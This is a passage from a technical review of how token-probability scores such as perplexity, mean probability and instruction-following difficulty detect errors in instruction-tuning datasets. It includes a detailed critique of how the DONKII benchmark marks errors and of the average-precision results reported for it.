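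When predictions are recorded also matters, especially in short runs. Pickler and colleagues record the prediction for an instance when it comes up during an epoch, so the first prediction comes from a model that has not yet trained on that instance. A checkpoint saved at the end of the first epoch has already trained on every instance once. Self-Instruct used only two epochs, so an average over saved checkpoints would include no prediction from before the model trained on the instance, and one from after it had trained on it twice.

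All of this relies on errors being learned late. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) reports the expected pattern for a text classifier trained with 40% wrong labels. The wrong labels tended to have higher losses than the right ones, and the gap narrowed as training went on. But *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) describes arithmetic tasks on which models memorised the wrong labels slightly faster than the right ones in the first epochs. The difference was larger when errors were rarer, and it appeared with three training algorithms. On these tasks, averaging over early epochs would make a detector less accurate. The runs used full-batch training, which computes each update from the whole dataset. Instruction tuning updates a pretrained model from small batches, so the reversal may not occur there. Du and colleagues also caution that models do not always generalise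 before they memorise.

Even after a model memorises an error, some evidence of it can remain in the model's intermediate layers. Du and colleagues read predictions from these layers in their four-layer addition model. At the second layer, they could read off the right first digit for about half of the memorised sums and the wrong one for only about 10%. By the third layer, the predictions were almost all the wrong digit. Token probabilities are computed after the final layer, so they miss this conflict, but some gradient-based detectors still work after memorisation.

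The opposite problem is that the model may never learn a correct answer. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned the instances of ten fine-tuning datasets into multiple-choice questions, with the dataset's answer as the correct option. After training converged, the models still consistently failed on an average of 15.3% of the instances. Inconsistent or noisy data was one of five causes. The others were missing background knowledge, a strong conflict with what the model learned in pretraining, forgetting of data seen earlier in the run, and too little training on rare or complex patterns.

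A contrary belief in the pretrained model is a particular problem for the margin score. If the model assigns a high probability to an outdated medical fact and the dataset has the correct one, the margin will be high and the instance will look like an error. Xue and colleagues found that further pretraining on documents about such facts raised accuracy by about 2 to 3 percentage points on four question sets, which suggests that the model was wrong in at least some of these conflicts. Their 15.3% counts wrong choices among a few options, not outputs with low token probabilities.

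### Difficulty scores

Many teams compute similar scores to select training data. They want a small set from which a model learns a lot, so they look for instances that are hard for the model, since it has little to gain from those it already handles. They use the score to choose which instances to keep, while an error detector ranks the same hard instances highest as suspected errors.

Evidence for keeping low-probability instances predates instruction tuning. In *Dataset Cartography*, a model trained only on the third of WinoGrande with consistently low probabilities scored 87.2% on a separate test set of pronoun questions, while a model trained on all of WinoGrande scored 86.0%. Wrong labels are also concentrated among these low-probability instances, so they include both errors and useful hard cases.

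For instruction data, the usual measure is instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, introduced. In the form now common, it compares the perplexity of an output with and without its instruction:

IFD = perplexity of the output given the instruction / perplexity of the output alone.

In both calculations, the model is given the earlier tokens of the output. A value below 1 means the instruction makes the output easier to predict, and a value near 1 means the instruction hardly helps.

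Li and colleagues originally divided the two losses. Later papers divide the perplexities, as *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026) does. Both ratios always fall on the same side of 1, but they can order instances differently, so two papers' rankings may not match even with the same model and data. If the instruction lowers an instance's perplexity from 1.22 to 1.11, the perplexity ratio is 0.91 and the loss ratio is about 0.52. If it lowers the perplexity from 20 to 7.4, the perplexity ratio is 0.37 and the loss ratio is 0.67.

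IFD rises clearly when an instruction is paired with the output of another instance. Suppose a pancake recipe has a perplexity of 4 on its own and 2 after an instruction to write it, so its IFD is 0.5. A processing mistake then attaches the recipe to an instruction to explain photosynthesis. The perplexity without the instruction is still 4, because the text has not changed. After the wrong instruction, the model gives the recipe's first words a low probability, and the perplexity might be 4.4, for an IFD of 1.1. The IFD would not be much higher for a long output, because the model can predict the rest of the recipe from its first few ingredients.

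Plain perplexity can miss this. A correct poem might have a perplexity of 12 on its own and 9 after its instruction. At 9, the poem looks far more suspect than the misplaced recipe at 4.4, but the poem's IFD is only 0.75. Dividing by the perplexity of the text alone removes much of the effect of text that is hard to predict even without the instruction.

Li and colleagues therefore treat a value above 1 as a sign that the instruction and the answer do not belong together. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) applies the same rule to code in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. It discards every pair with an IFD of 1 or more, on the grounds that this limit follows from the definition and needs no tuning. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) uses the rule to clean preference data, in which people have chosen between two answers. It removes pairs above 1, then a share of the pairs with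 the lowest values, which are assumed to be too easy to teach the model anything.

An IFD of 1 is a natural threshold for judging whether an instruction helps to predict an answer, but not whether the answer is right. Output A, with its wrong digit, has a perplexity of 1.48 given the instruction. If its perplexity without the instruction were 3, its IFD would be 0.49. With the right digit, at a probability of 0.9, its IFD would be 0.37. Both values are far below 1 because the instruction helps to predict the other nine tokens. A filter at 1 can catch a swapped answer, but it will usually pass a wrong calculation or a false date in an answer that otherwise keeps to the subject.

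A good instance can also have a high IFD. Li and colleagues counted the most common verb-noun pairs in Alpaca's instructions. Among the 5% of instances with the highest IFD, "write story" appeared 119 times and "generate story" 98 times. Among the lowest 5%, "rewrite sentence" appeared 155 times and "edit sentence" 89 times. A request to edit a sentence contains most of the words of its answer. But many different stories could answer a request for a story, so the instruction doesn't help much in predicting the one that follows, however good that story is.

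They removed instances with an IFD above 1 and trained on those with the highest remaining scores. A model trained on about 5% of Alpaca beat the model trained on all of it in 49 of 100 comparisons by human judges, tied in 25 and lost 26. Selecting the lowest IFD gave the worst models in their tests, and selecting the highest plain loss also did clearly worse than using the full dataset. Errors therefore probably don't dominate the top of the IFD ranking below 1, although nobody counted them. Plain loss may have done poorly because its top-ranked instances contain more errors, or only because they are odd texts.

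Later papers interpret IFD in different ways. *Superfiltering* (2024) computes it with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and keeps the instances with the highest scores below 1 as the best training data for much larger models. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) uses IFD to find translations that are hard but learnable, and computes it with the model that will be trained on them, since difficulty varies between models. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025), however, takes a high IFD as a sign that the instruction is ambiguous or unhelpful. That interpretation would be right for the fruit-sorting instruction without category names, but not for a request for a story, which is open-ended by design.

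A single average may also be too coarse for either purpose. *T-SHIRT* (2025) shows two instances from a version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4. Their IFD values are nearly the same, but their scores differ sharply when only selected tokens are included. Many tokens in an answer follow from grammar or the words just before them and depend little on the instruction, so including them can hide how well the answer fits. A similar selection might help an error detector find the wrong digit, if it keeps the digit and drops the easy tokens around it.

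Han and Huang tested whether hard instances also make good demonstrations by placing each candidate in the prompt and measuring how far it lowered the IFD of related instances. The tenth of the data with the highest IFD and the tenth with the most helpful demonstrations overlapped by 10.1% in one dataset and 14.4% in the other, when chance would give 10%. Over the whole ranking, the correlations were 0.39 and 0.26. Difficulty is evidently a poor predictor of how much an individual instance will help as a demonstration. It was still a good basis for selecting training data, since training on 10% of the data, chosen for high IFD, beat training on the full set in their pairwise comparisons.

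### Perplexity and the model's own style

Perplexity also depends on style, even among correct answers. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Ren, Chen and Liu, 2025) compared training answers that stronger models had written under different prompts. The stronger models had the reference answers and up to three attempts at each question, so the sets differed mostly in wording and reasoning. For Mistral-7B on school mathematics, step-by-step answers had an average perplexity of 2.09, and direct answers by Claude had 1.96. Training on the step-by-step answers still produced the more accurate model, at 62.7% against 59.2%.

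Ren and colleagues propose self-aligned perplexity to measure fit more closely. The model to be trained first writes its own answer to a different question from the same set. This answer goes into the prompt as an example of style, and the model computes the perplexity of the candidate answer. The example makes a candidate in an unfamiliar style less probable. In the mathematics example, the order reverses, with perplexities of 2.26 for the step-by-step answers and 2.45 for the direct ones, which is in line with the training results.

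The idea behind it is that a familiar answer is one that resembles what the model might write. Ren and colleagues express this as an average over the model's possible answers y:

familiarity(ŷ) = Σ s(y, ŷ) P(y),

where ŷ is the candidate and s measures how similar two answers are in meaning. If s counts only identical texts as similar, the sum reduces to the probability of ŷ itself, which is what perplexity uses. An answer that the model would have given in other words then gets no credit for the resemblance. Self-aligned perplexity is a cheap substitute for the full sum, which would require the model to write and compare many answers.

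Ren and colleagues use the score to choose a method of generating answers, not to judge individual answers. They average it over 50 answers from each method and pick the method with the lowest value. This gave an average accuracy of 64.19% across their tasks, compared with 62.97% for the average method. The score's weakness for error detection is that a wrong answer in the model's usual style could score better than a correct one in another style. A model also assigns high probability to its own mistakes, and Ren and colleagues found that the example in the prompt need not be correct, because it mainly supplies the style.

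## How people mark errors to test detectors against

Researchers have to test a detector on marked errors to find out how often it misses a wrong digit or mistakes an unusual style for an error. An instance is marked either because people judged it wrong or because someone deliberately put an error in it. A good detector ranks these instances as more likely to be wrong than those without errors. The test needs only a judgment of whether each output is wrong, which takes less work than writing a correction.

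Marking a whole dataset takes too long. Weber-Genzel and colleagues worked with about 424,000 instances from P3 and considered it impractical to annotate them all manually. At one minute per instance, it would take one person about 7,000 hours. A random sample takes less time to mark but contains few errors if errors are rare. At the 2% rate that Klie and colleagues give as typical of well-known labelled datasets, 1,000 instances would contain about 20 errors.

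Checking every instance works best for small sets with many errors. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) describes a hand check of two evaluation sets, of 275 and 100 instances, that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic. About 42% of the instances in each set had annotation errors. The total is roughly 160 errors, slightly more than in the Alpaca part of DONKII.

### Clean, erroneous and unmarked instances

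DONKII labels only a small part of each dataset. Each of its three parts has a set judged clean, a set known to contain errors, and a remainder that nobody checked.

| Part | Erroneous | Clean | Unmarked | Origin of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | 12,237 | 12,237 | 399,472 | Planted |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 585 | 1,088 | 101,783 | Natural |
| Alpaca | 146 | 173 | 48,425 | Natural |

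The model trains on all three sets, but the test measures only how well a score separates the erroneous instances from the clean ones. Training includes the remainder because the scores are meant for ordinary training runs. A model trained on only the 319 marked Alpaca instances would learn little about what a normal answer looks like.

The test leaves out the remainder because nobody knows whether a highly ranked instance there is a false alarm or a real error. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) started from an existing dataset in which people had explained the factual errors in texts, but the explanations often omitted some of the errors. A model that found one of the omitted errors would have lost points for it. The researchers therefore had a language model propose further errors, and people checked each proposal.

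Leaving out the remainder makes errors far more common in the test than in most real data. Errors make up half of the marked instances in P3, 35% in Super-NaturalInstructions and 46% in Alpaca. If a detector flagged 60% of the erroneous instances and 20% of the clean ones, 75% of its flags on the P3 test would be correct. In a dataset where 5% of the instances are wrong, only about 14% of its flags would be correct.

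### Planted errors in P3

The team inserted errors into P3 themselves to have full control over their number and types. Before doing so, they looked for faults already in the data. They scored each task (one older dataset combined with one prompt template) by the perplexity of its instances, then read the highest-scoring instances in the top 20 tasks, where they found empty outputs, incorrect outputs and truncated prompts. They rebuilt the empty outputs, removed tasks with many poor outputs and discarded instances too long for the model.

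They then planted four types of fault, each in five randomly chosen tasks:

- **Emptied output:** every instance in the task has an empty output.
- **Weak output:** each instance has a 50% chance of receiving an output written by Llama-7b, an early and fairly weak language model.
- **Truncated prompt:** each instance has a 50% chance of losing half of its prompt.
- **Swapped output:** each instance has a 50% chance of receiving the output of another instance.

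The first three imitate faults the team had found in P3. AED researchers often plant errors by swapping. Of the planted errors, 9,777 are in outputs and 2,460 are truncated prompts.

The clean set comes from the unaltered versions of the same 20 tasks. It is exactly the same size as the erroneous set, which suggests that each altered instance is paired with its original. If so, the model trained on both a right and a wrong answer to the same prompt. A real template fault usually leaves no correct copy beside the faulty one.

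Some of the planted errors may not be errors. Llama-7b's answers will sometimes be correct, and a prompt cut in half may still contain everything the task needs. If a task has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, randomly swapping answers within it leaves about half of them unchanged. Weber-Genzel and colleagues do not describe a check for such cases.

### Why planted errors are easier to find

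Some researchers plant errors in the data themselves, such as bugs in code or swapped names in summaries. This takes little work, and they know exactly where each error is. But planted errors may stand out more than the mistakes people make.

Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, compared random label errors with human ones on a set of tweets in which every token is labeled with its part of speech. In one version of the data, they replaced 5% of the labels at random. In others, they used wrong labels that human annotators had given to the same tokens. They trained a classifier on each version and compared the losses. The random errors had distinctly higher losses than the clean labels, but the losses for human errors overlapped heavily with those for clean labels. Human errors depend on the text, so a model can learn the pattern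 behind them.

The same overlap appeared with natural errors that crowdworkers had confirmed in film reviews. One review is labeled "negative", although its writer would "definitely" recommend the film.

The results of Klie and colleagues also suggest that planted errors are easier to detect than natural ones. The averaging method from *Dataset Cartography* reached an average precision of 0.98 on travel enquiries with randomly changed labels, but only 0.25 on film reviews with natural errors. The two datasets also differ in their tasks and error rates, so the gap isn't due to planting alone.

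A swapped output in P3 is much like a random label, a mistake no annotator would make. High scores on P3 are therefore weak evidence that a detector would find the errors people leave in data. The outputs from Llama-7b are probably closer to the natural errors in model-written data. Emptied outputs are closer to a real conversion fault, since they affect a whole task.

### Natural errors from a revision history

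The contributors to Super-NaturalInstructions reviewed one another's tasks on GitHub, which keeps old versions of files. To recover errors that reviewers had since corrected, Weber-Genzel and colleagues compared the first uploaded version of each task with the current one. Of the 1,613 tasks they could download, 455 had at least one changed output.

A reviewer may have changed an output only to tidy its wording, so a change does not always indicate an error. Two of the researchers and a master's student therefore compared the original and changed outputs. They kept the 17 of 455 tasks for which all three agreed that at least 90% of the changed instances contained an error.

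For each of these 17 tasks, the team marked up to 64 changed instances from the oldest version as erroneous and 64 instances from the newest version as clean. This gives 1,088 clean instances but only 585 erroneous ones, because some tasks had fewer than 64 changes. At least 503 of the clean instances therefore can't be corrections of marked errors.

Under the 90% rule, about 58 of the 585 marked errors could be correct outputs. The rule also rejects a task in which 80% of the changed outputs were wrong. Errors from such a task are also missing from the unmarked set, because that set uses the newest version. The test therefore consists of errors that affected nearly all of a task's changed instances, and isolated errors are largely missing. It also contains only errors that reviewers noticed, which may be easier to find than those they missed.

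### Alpaca instances and their partners

For Alpaca, the team collected 300 instances that were missing from the volunteers' cleaned version because the volunteers had changed or removed them. They used BM25, a search formula that scores texts by the words they share, to pair each one with the most similar instance in the cleaned version. Three of the researchers then judged whether one instance in each pair was clearly preferable because the other contained at least one error. If all three agreed, the preferred instance went into the clean set and the other into the erroneous set.

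An instance's partner can be a different instance rather than a corrected version of it. One example pairs the instance about the Great Western Erg and the Great Eastern Erg in the Sahara with one that asks for the species of a bird in a missing picture and has the output "Western Great Egret". The two have little in common except the words "Great" and "Western". The Sahara instance is better because a text-only model can't see the bird.

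Each pair should add one instance to each set, but the clean set has 27 more than the erroneous set. Weber-Genzel and colleagues do not explain the difference. More than 120 of the 300 pairs produced no marked error because the annotators either considered the two instances equal or could not agree.

The volunteers' work also affected which errors could be marked. *Dataset Card for Alpaca-Cleaned* lists invented answers to instructions about internet content first among the faults, and instances that need a browser or an image are the second-largest category in this part of DONKII. A subtle mistake that no volunteer noticed is still in the cleaned version, so an instance could not become one of the 300 candidates because of it.

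### Rules for judging a pair

Annotators had four choices for each comparison: A is better, B is better, the two are the same, or "I don't know". They could also add a comment. They didn't know which version each instance or task came from. Weber-Genzel and colleagues told them to make only relative judgements and ignore "absolute quality", so if both instances were poor but one was clearly worse, the other counted as better.

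Annotators also had to be lenient, choosing "the same" when they were unsure whether something was an error. For Alpaca, they also had to choose it when both outputs could be interpreted as correct or when the preference felt strongly subjective. The team favoured precision over quantity, which makes the marked errors more credible but leaves out many borderline cases. Detectors will face those cases in real use, so they will probably perform worse there than on DONKII.

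The annotators first judged each comparison alone and then discussed it at a roundtable. The team chose this over a majority vote because even experts sometimes missed crucial details and changed their verdicts once someone pointed those details out. In a vote, two annotators who missed a wrong number could have outvoted the one who saw it.

The procedure required unanimous agreement on every mark, so the team can't give a reliable agreement rate. The final marks don't show how hard the decisions were or how often one annotator persuaded the others. The verdicts from before the discussion could have provided a rough rate, although it would have counted every oversight as a disagreement.

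An agreement rate can expose serious problems. Chong and colleagues repeated an earlier check of 1,000 Amazon reviews whose labels a detector had flagged, with five crowdworkers judging each review. Under the original procedure, agreement was 0.014 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Some workers had spent too little time to read the text. With stricter conditions, agreement rose to 0.556 and many verdicts changed:

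| Original verdict | Reviews | Verdict reversed under the new procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong, with a majority for one replacement | 302 | 117 now judged correct |
| Label wrong, with no such majority | 430 | 211 now judged correct |
| Label correct | 268 | 106 now judged wrong |

There is no reason to suspect such carelessness in DONKII, where the annotators were researchers and a student. But expertise doesn't guarantee reliable marks. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports that researchers who knew the task well checked 108 error marks that people had made in texts generated from data, and judged only 45.3% of them correct.

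### How far to trust the marks

An instance in the clean set may contain an error, since it only had to be better than its partner. In the song example from the guidelines, the preferred answer breaks the same rule about release dates as the rejected one. If a detector ranks such an instance as suspect, the test counts this as a mistake. In the first version of their paper, Weber-Genzel and colleagues only assumed that the clean set had no errors. In the published version, they write in one place that it contains none and in another that it contains "few to no errors", which fits the procedure better. Checking each clean instance separately would show whether any errors remain, and the Alpaca part has only 173 instances to check.

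Using perplexity to find error types in P3 could also bias the test, because perplexity is one of the scores being tested. Weber-Genzel and colleagues were less likely to notice, and therefore to plant, types of error that don't raise perplexity. They acknowledge the possible bias but consider it minimal, because their purely manual analysis of Super-NaturalInstructions found similar categories. This is fairly convincing for broad categories such as incorrect outputs. They also planted the errors in randomly chosen tasks, so perplexity did not select the individual test cases. But a wrong digit in a long answer belongs to the same broad category as an entirely wrong answer and is much harder for perplexity to detect. The bias could also favour the other three scores, since they use the same token probabilities.

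More recent work combines detection and marking. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), an AI agent writes a report on each example in a set of database queries, and experts review the reported problems before deciding on the final label. This saves time, but the experts can easily miss an error that the agent did not report. The paper also compares the agent's error count with that of an earlier expert audit, which gives some idea of how much the agent missed.

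The guidelines are also unclear about formatting. Annotators had to ignore differences in layout, but the formatting category includes punctuation used in place of spaces, which they could reasonably treat as layout.

All 64 formatting errors in Super-NaturalInstructions appear to come from one task, so a detector's result on formatting errors would reflect only that task. The maximum per task is 64, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues give a random baseline of 50% for the category, which is what 64 errors and 64 clean instances from one task would produce. By the same arithmetic, the two noise errors come from one task, the three wrong-modality errors from two, and the remaining 516 errors, all incorrect outputs, from thirteen.

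The whole Super-NaturalInstructions part has this weakness to some degree. Instances of one task share an instruction and often the same fault, so a detector tends to find or miss them together. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent cases n clustered ones are worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the average number of cases per cluster and ρ measures how similar the cases within a cluster are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Here n is 585 and m is about 34. If ρ is 0.1, the errors are worth about 135 independent cases. At 0.5 they are worth about 33, and at 1 only 17. Nobody has measured ρ for these tasks, but a value near zero is unlikely when one mistake caused most of a task's errors.

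The team trained each model with three random seeds, except perhaps the largest, whose reported deviations are almost all zero on P3 and Alpaca. The spread between seeds reflects chance in training and doesn't measure how the ranking of the scores might change with a different set of 17 tasks. P3 has the same problem, since its 12,237 errors come from only 20 tasks. Alpaca doesn't group its instances into tasks, so its errors are closer to independent cases, but three of its five error categories contain only 13 or 14 errors each.

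## How well probability scores rank the marked errors

Mean token probability ranked the marked errors best in all three parts of DONKII. Its advantage over random order was large for the planted errors in P3 and much smaller for the natural errors in Super-NaturalInstructions and Alpaca. Weber-Genzel and colleagues, who released these results in 2023 and published the final version in 2024, measured ranking quality with average precision. Average precision values mean little unless the reader also knows how common errors are in the test.

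### Average precision

To compute average precision (AP), go down the ranking from the most suspect instance and stop at each error. At each stop, calculate the precision, which is the share of errors among the instances seen so far. AP is the mean of these values:

AP = (1/R) × (1/n₁ + 2/n₂ + … + R/n_R),

where R is the number of errors and n₁ to n_R are their ranks. Suppose that three of six instances contain errors, and a detector puts them at ranks 1, 3 and 6. Then

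AP = (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 ≈ 0.72.

People usually compare this with the base rate, here 0.5, because a random order scores about that much. In a set this small, "about" hides a lot. Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, shows that the true average over all random orders is higher than the base rate, since every error counts itself in the precision at its own rank. For N instances, the exact value works out as

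expected AP = [H + (N − H) × (R − 1)/(N − 1)] / N, with H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

With three errors among six instances, a random ranking has an expected average precision of 0.645, so 0.72 is only slightly better than chance. The gap between this expected value and the proportion of errors, here 0.5, shrinks as the set grows, and Bestgen found it to be below 0.01 from about 600 instances.

Another common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen error ranks above a randomly chosen clean instance. The example has nine such pairs, and five are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.56. Random order gives 0.5 at any base rate. AUC also gives every part of the ranking equal weight. Moving an error from rank 3 to rank 2 or from rank 6 to rank 5 corrects one pair, so either move adds 0.11 to the AUC. The first move also adds 0.11 to AP, but the second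 adds only 0.03. Klie and colleagues advise against using AUC for error detection because it makes detectors look much too good when correct labels far outnumber wrong ones.

They also report recall at a fixed budget, which is the share of all errors found by checking the top 10% of the ranking. In the example, checking the top three instances finds two of the three errors. This measure is closest to what a team with limited time wants to know, but it requires the total number of errors, which nobody knows for a real dataset. Klie and colleagues suggest that experts carefully annotate a subset to estimate it. Having many errors in the test set also limits how high recall can go. The top 10% of the marked Alpaca instances is 32 instances, so even a perfect ranking would find only 22% of the 146 errors. DONKII's published results use only AP.

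### Results on the three datasets

Weber-Genzel and colleagues used T5, a family of Google language models, in four sizes from 60 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained separate models for each dataset for ten epochs, with three random seeds. Combining the four sizes with four scores gives 16 settings per dataset. The table shows the AP, in percent, of mean token probability, with the best size for each dataset in bold.

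| Dataset | Base rate | 60 million | 220 million | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | 50.0 | **84.3** | 81.7 | 77.4 | 66.0 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 34.9 | 30.3 | 42.4 | **48.1** | 38.9 |
| Alpaca | 45.1 | **55.4** | 51.9 | 48.9 | 53.1 |

The best settings beat the base rate by 34.3, 13.2 and 10.3 percentage points. The Alpaca figure is slightly too high. Its published counts of 146 erroneous and 173 clean instances imply a base rate of 45.8%, but the exact chance level for a set of that size is 46.7%, and the best setting beats that by 8.7 points.

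*Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings* (2025) derives the variance of AP as well as its expected value, because the expected value alone doesn't show how far a random ranking's AP might be from it. Over a full ranking of N instances with base rate p, the standard deviation is roughly √(p(1 − p)/N), or 2.8 points for Alpaca. The best result there is about three standard deviations above chance, so it is unlikely to be luck, even though it is the best of 16 settings. The 770-million-parameter model's 48.9 is within one standard deviation of chance.

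Mean probability ranked the errors best overall, followed by perplexity. Averaged over the three datasets, mean probability scored between 52.7 and 58.7 depending on model size, and perplexity between 49.1 and 53.9. The minimum probability and the margin were nearly useless as general detectors, scoring between 41.6 and 47.4 against an average base rate of 43.3.

Mean probability leads perplexity overall because of the two converted datasets, which have short outputs. On Alpaca, perplexity did better with the 220-million and 770-million models and tied with the largest. Its average over the four sizes was 53.4, against 52.3 for mean probability. Perplexity may do worse on short outputs because it has no upper limit, so a correct but surprising one-word answer with a probability of 0.001 scores 1,000 and goes to the top of the ranking. In a longer answer, the other tokens reduce the effect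 of a single surprising one. The results give little reason to prefer either score for long answers written by a model.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also chose the best model size for each dataset using the same marked errors they used to report the result. A team with a new dataset has no marked errors, so it can't choose this way. Weber-Genzel and colleagues recommend starting with the 220-million-parameter model because it is efficient and did well on average. It beat the base rate by 31.7, 7.5 and 6.8 points, and these figures are a fairer guide to what such a team could expect.

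### Why the largest model was not the best

On classification and token labelling, Klie and colleagues mostly found that models that were better at their task were also better at finding errors. In DONKII, AP on P3 fell steadily as the models grew. On Super-NaturalInstructions, AP rose with model size up to 770 million parameters and then dropped by more than nine points, and on Alpaca it followed no clear pattern.

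Cross-validation may explain the difference, because it kept the classifiers from memorising the labels they were checking, whereas the T5 models trained on every instance ten times. A larger model is better at predicting the right answer, but it can also memorise a wrong one sooner, and which effect is stronger may depend on the dataset. All four model sizes also used the same learning rate, 0.001, which may have suited some better than others.

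The results from the last epoch alone partly fit this explanation. The drops of 1.3 points on P3, 3.9 on Super-NaturalInstructions and 1.2 on Alpaca are about 4%, 30% and 12% of the advantage over the base rate. The early epochs therefore contributed most on Super-NaturalInstructions, where the errors are natural and systematic, but most of the advantage remained there without them. Scoring held-out instances with each model size would separate the two effects.

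### Scores below random

On Super-NaturalInstructions, only mean probability beat the base rate of 34.9, and only with models of at least 220 million parameters. Nine of the twelve settings with these larger models were below the base rate. With the smallest model, all four scores were below it, at 27.9 to 30.7.

A score this far below random means the model tended to give the marked errors higher probabilities than the clean instances. A team checking instances in this order would tend to reach the clean ones first, and would find errors faster by checking at random. If the instances were independent, chance would move AP by only about 1.2 points, far too little to explain the shortfall. But the errors come from just 17 tasks, so a few unusual tasks could lower the overall score.

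Systematic mistakes are one likely cause. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of 400,000 labelled documents, describes errors so frequent and consistent that a model learns them as the convention and predicts the wrong labels with high confidence. Something similar could happen in an instruction task whose outputs are "1" to "4" when the options are A to D. The pattern is perfectly regular, so a small model can learn it without understanding the questions.

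That explains why errors might look normal, but to rank below random they must look more normal than the corrections. This could happen if the faulty outputs were simpler. For example, if a conversion script gave most questions in a task the same label, a model would soon predict that label with near certainty, while the corrected labels would vary and so have lower probabilities. The larger models may have avoided this problem because they learned enough of the task to assign the correct labels reasonable probabilities.

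Differences between tasks could have the same effect. The test ranks instances from all 17 tasks in one list, and a "yes" or "no" normally has a higher probability than a free sentence. Some tasks contributed far fewer errors than clean instances. If those tasks had free-text outputs, their clean instances would fill the top of the list and push AP below the base rate, even if the score worked well within each task. Ranking each task separately would show how much of the shortfall this explains.

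### Results by error category

Weber-Genzel and colleagues broke down the results for mean probability by type of error, using the best model size for each dataset. Most categories are so small that the exact chance level differs noticeably from the base rate, so the fifth column gives the exact chance level, calculated from the set sizes implied by the published counts and base rates.

| Dataset | Category | Errors | Base rate | Exact chance | AP |
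|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | Faulty output | 9,777 | 50.0 | 50 | 89.4 |
| P3 | Truncated prompt | 2,460 | 50.0 | 50 | 68.0 |
| Alpaca | Incorrect output | 13 | 37.0 | 43 | 62.6 |
| Alpaca | Underspecified input | 13 | 48.0 | 54 | 72.2 |
| Alpaca | Facts and mathematics | 14 | 29.8 | 35 | 55.7 |
| Alpaca | Wrong modality | 29 | 50.9 | 54 | 61.5 |
| Alpaca | Noise | 77 | 48.4 | 50 | 49.8 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | Incorrect output | 516 | 38.2 | 39 | 51.7 |
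| Super-NaturalInstructions | Formatting | 64 | 50.0 | 52 | 51.9 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | Wrong modality | 3 | 2.3 | 6 | 14.9 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | Noise | 2 | 3.0 | 9 | 30.6 |

P3 has by far the most errors, and its figures are the most stable. Truncated prompts were harder to find than faulty outputs, as one would expect, because truncating a prompt leaves the output unchanged. The output's probability falls only if the missing half of the prompt contained something needed to predict it.

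Mean probability failed on noise in Alpaca and on formatting errors in Super-NaturalInstructions, where its results almost exactly match chance. Noise makes up more than half of Alpaca's marked errors, which probably explains much of the weak overall result for that dataset. The scores can hardly reflect noise that is only in the input, and many teams would not mind missing such cases. The formatting errors are in the output, but they probably all come from one task, so the model could learn them as part of that task.

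Other settings did better on these two categories, beating the base rate by up to 18.1 points for noise and 13.7 for formatting. Both figures come from the best of many settings, chosen after the results were known, so they would need to be confirmed on new errors.

The result for facts and mathematics is encouraging, because averaging should hide a single wrong number in a fluent answer. The AP of 55.7 is about 20 points above exact chance. However, there are only 14 such errors, and the AP of a random ranking has a standard deviation of nearly 7 points for a set of this size. For underspecified inputs the standard deviation is almost 10 points, so even an AP of 72.2 is less than two standard deviations above chance. The wrong-modality result for Alpaca is only about one standard deviation above chance.

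The smallest categories contain too few errors to support any conclusion. Two noise errors at ranks 3 and 7 among 66 instances would give an AP of 31%, close to the reported 30.6%. A random order would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and moving one error by a few places would change the AP considerably. Weber-Genzel and colleagues call for a larger annotation effort before anyone relies on the results by category.

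### Scoring whole tasks

Errors in converted datasets often affect most of a task's instances, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried to find faulty tasks instead of faulty instances. For each task in Super-NaturalInstructions, they took the mean or median of its instances' error scores and ranked the tasks by the result. Combining the scores should reduce the effect of individual wording. Ranking tasks also helps with repair, because a person who finds a faulty template can correct all of its instances at once.

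Perplexity was the best score for whole tasks, with an AP of 69.3, and the median generally worked better than the mean. Weber-Genzel and colleagues compare the 69.3 with the 48.1 for single instances and suggest that scoring by task may help to find systematic errors. But the two numbers can't be compared without a random baseline for whole tasks, which they don't give.

The missing random baseline depends on which tasks the test ranked. If it ranked the 17 faulty tasks among all 1,613, random order would score about 1.5%, and 69.3 would be an outstanding result. If it ranked the faulty versions of the 17 tasks against their 17 corrected versions, random order would score about 55%, with a standard deviation of nearly 9 points, and 69.3 would be modest and possibly due to chance. The paper says only that the procedure was the same as for instances, and that procedure left out everything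 unmarked. The smaller comparison is therefore more likely, but not certain.

### What the same detector would do on rarer errors

Take again a detector that catches 60% of the errors and wrongly flags 20% of the clean instances. If b is the base rate, the share of its flags that are correct is

precision = 0.6b / (0.6b + 0.2(1 − b)).

For 1,000 instances, this gives:

| Base rate | Errors caught | Clean instances flagged | Precision |
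|---|---|---|---|
| 46% (Alpaca test) | 276 of 460 | 108 of 540 | 72% |
| 28% | 168 of 280 | 144 of 720 | 54% |
| 5% | 30 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 14% |
| 2% | 12 of 20 | 196 of 980 | 6% |

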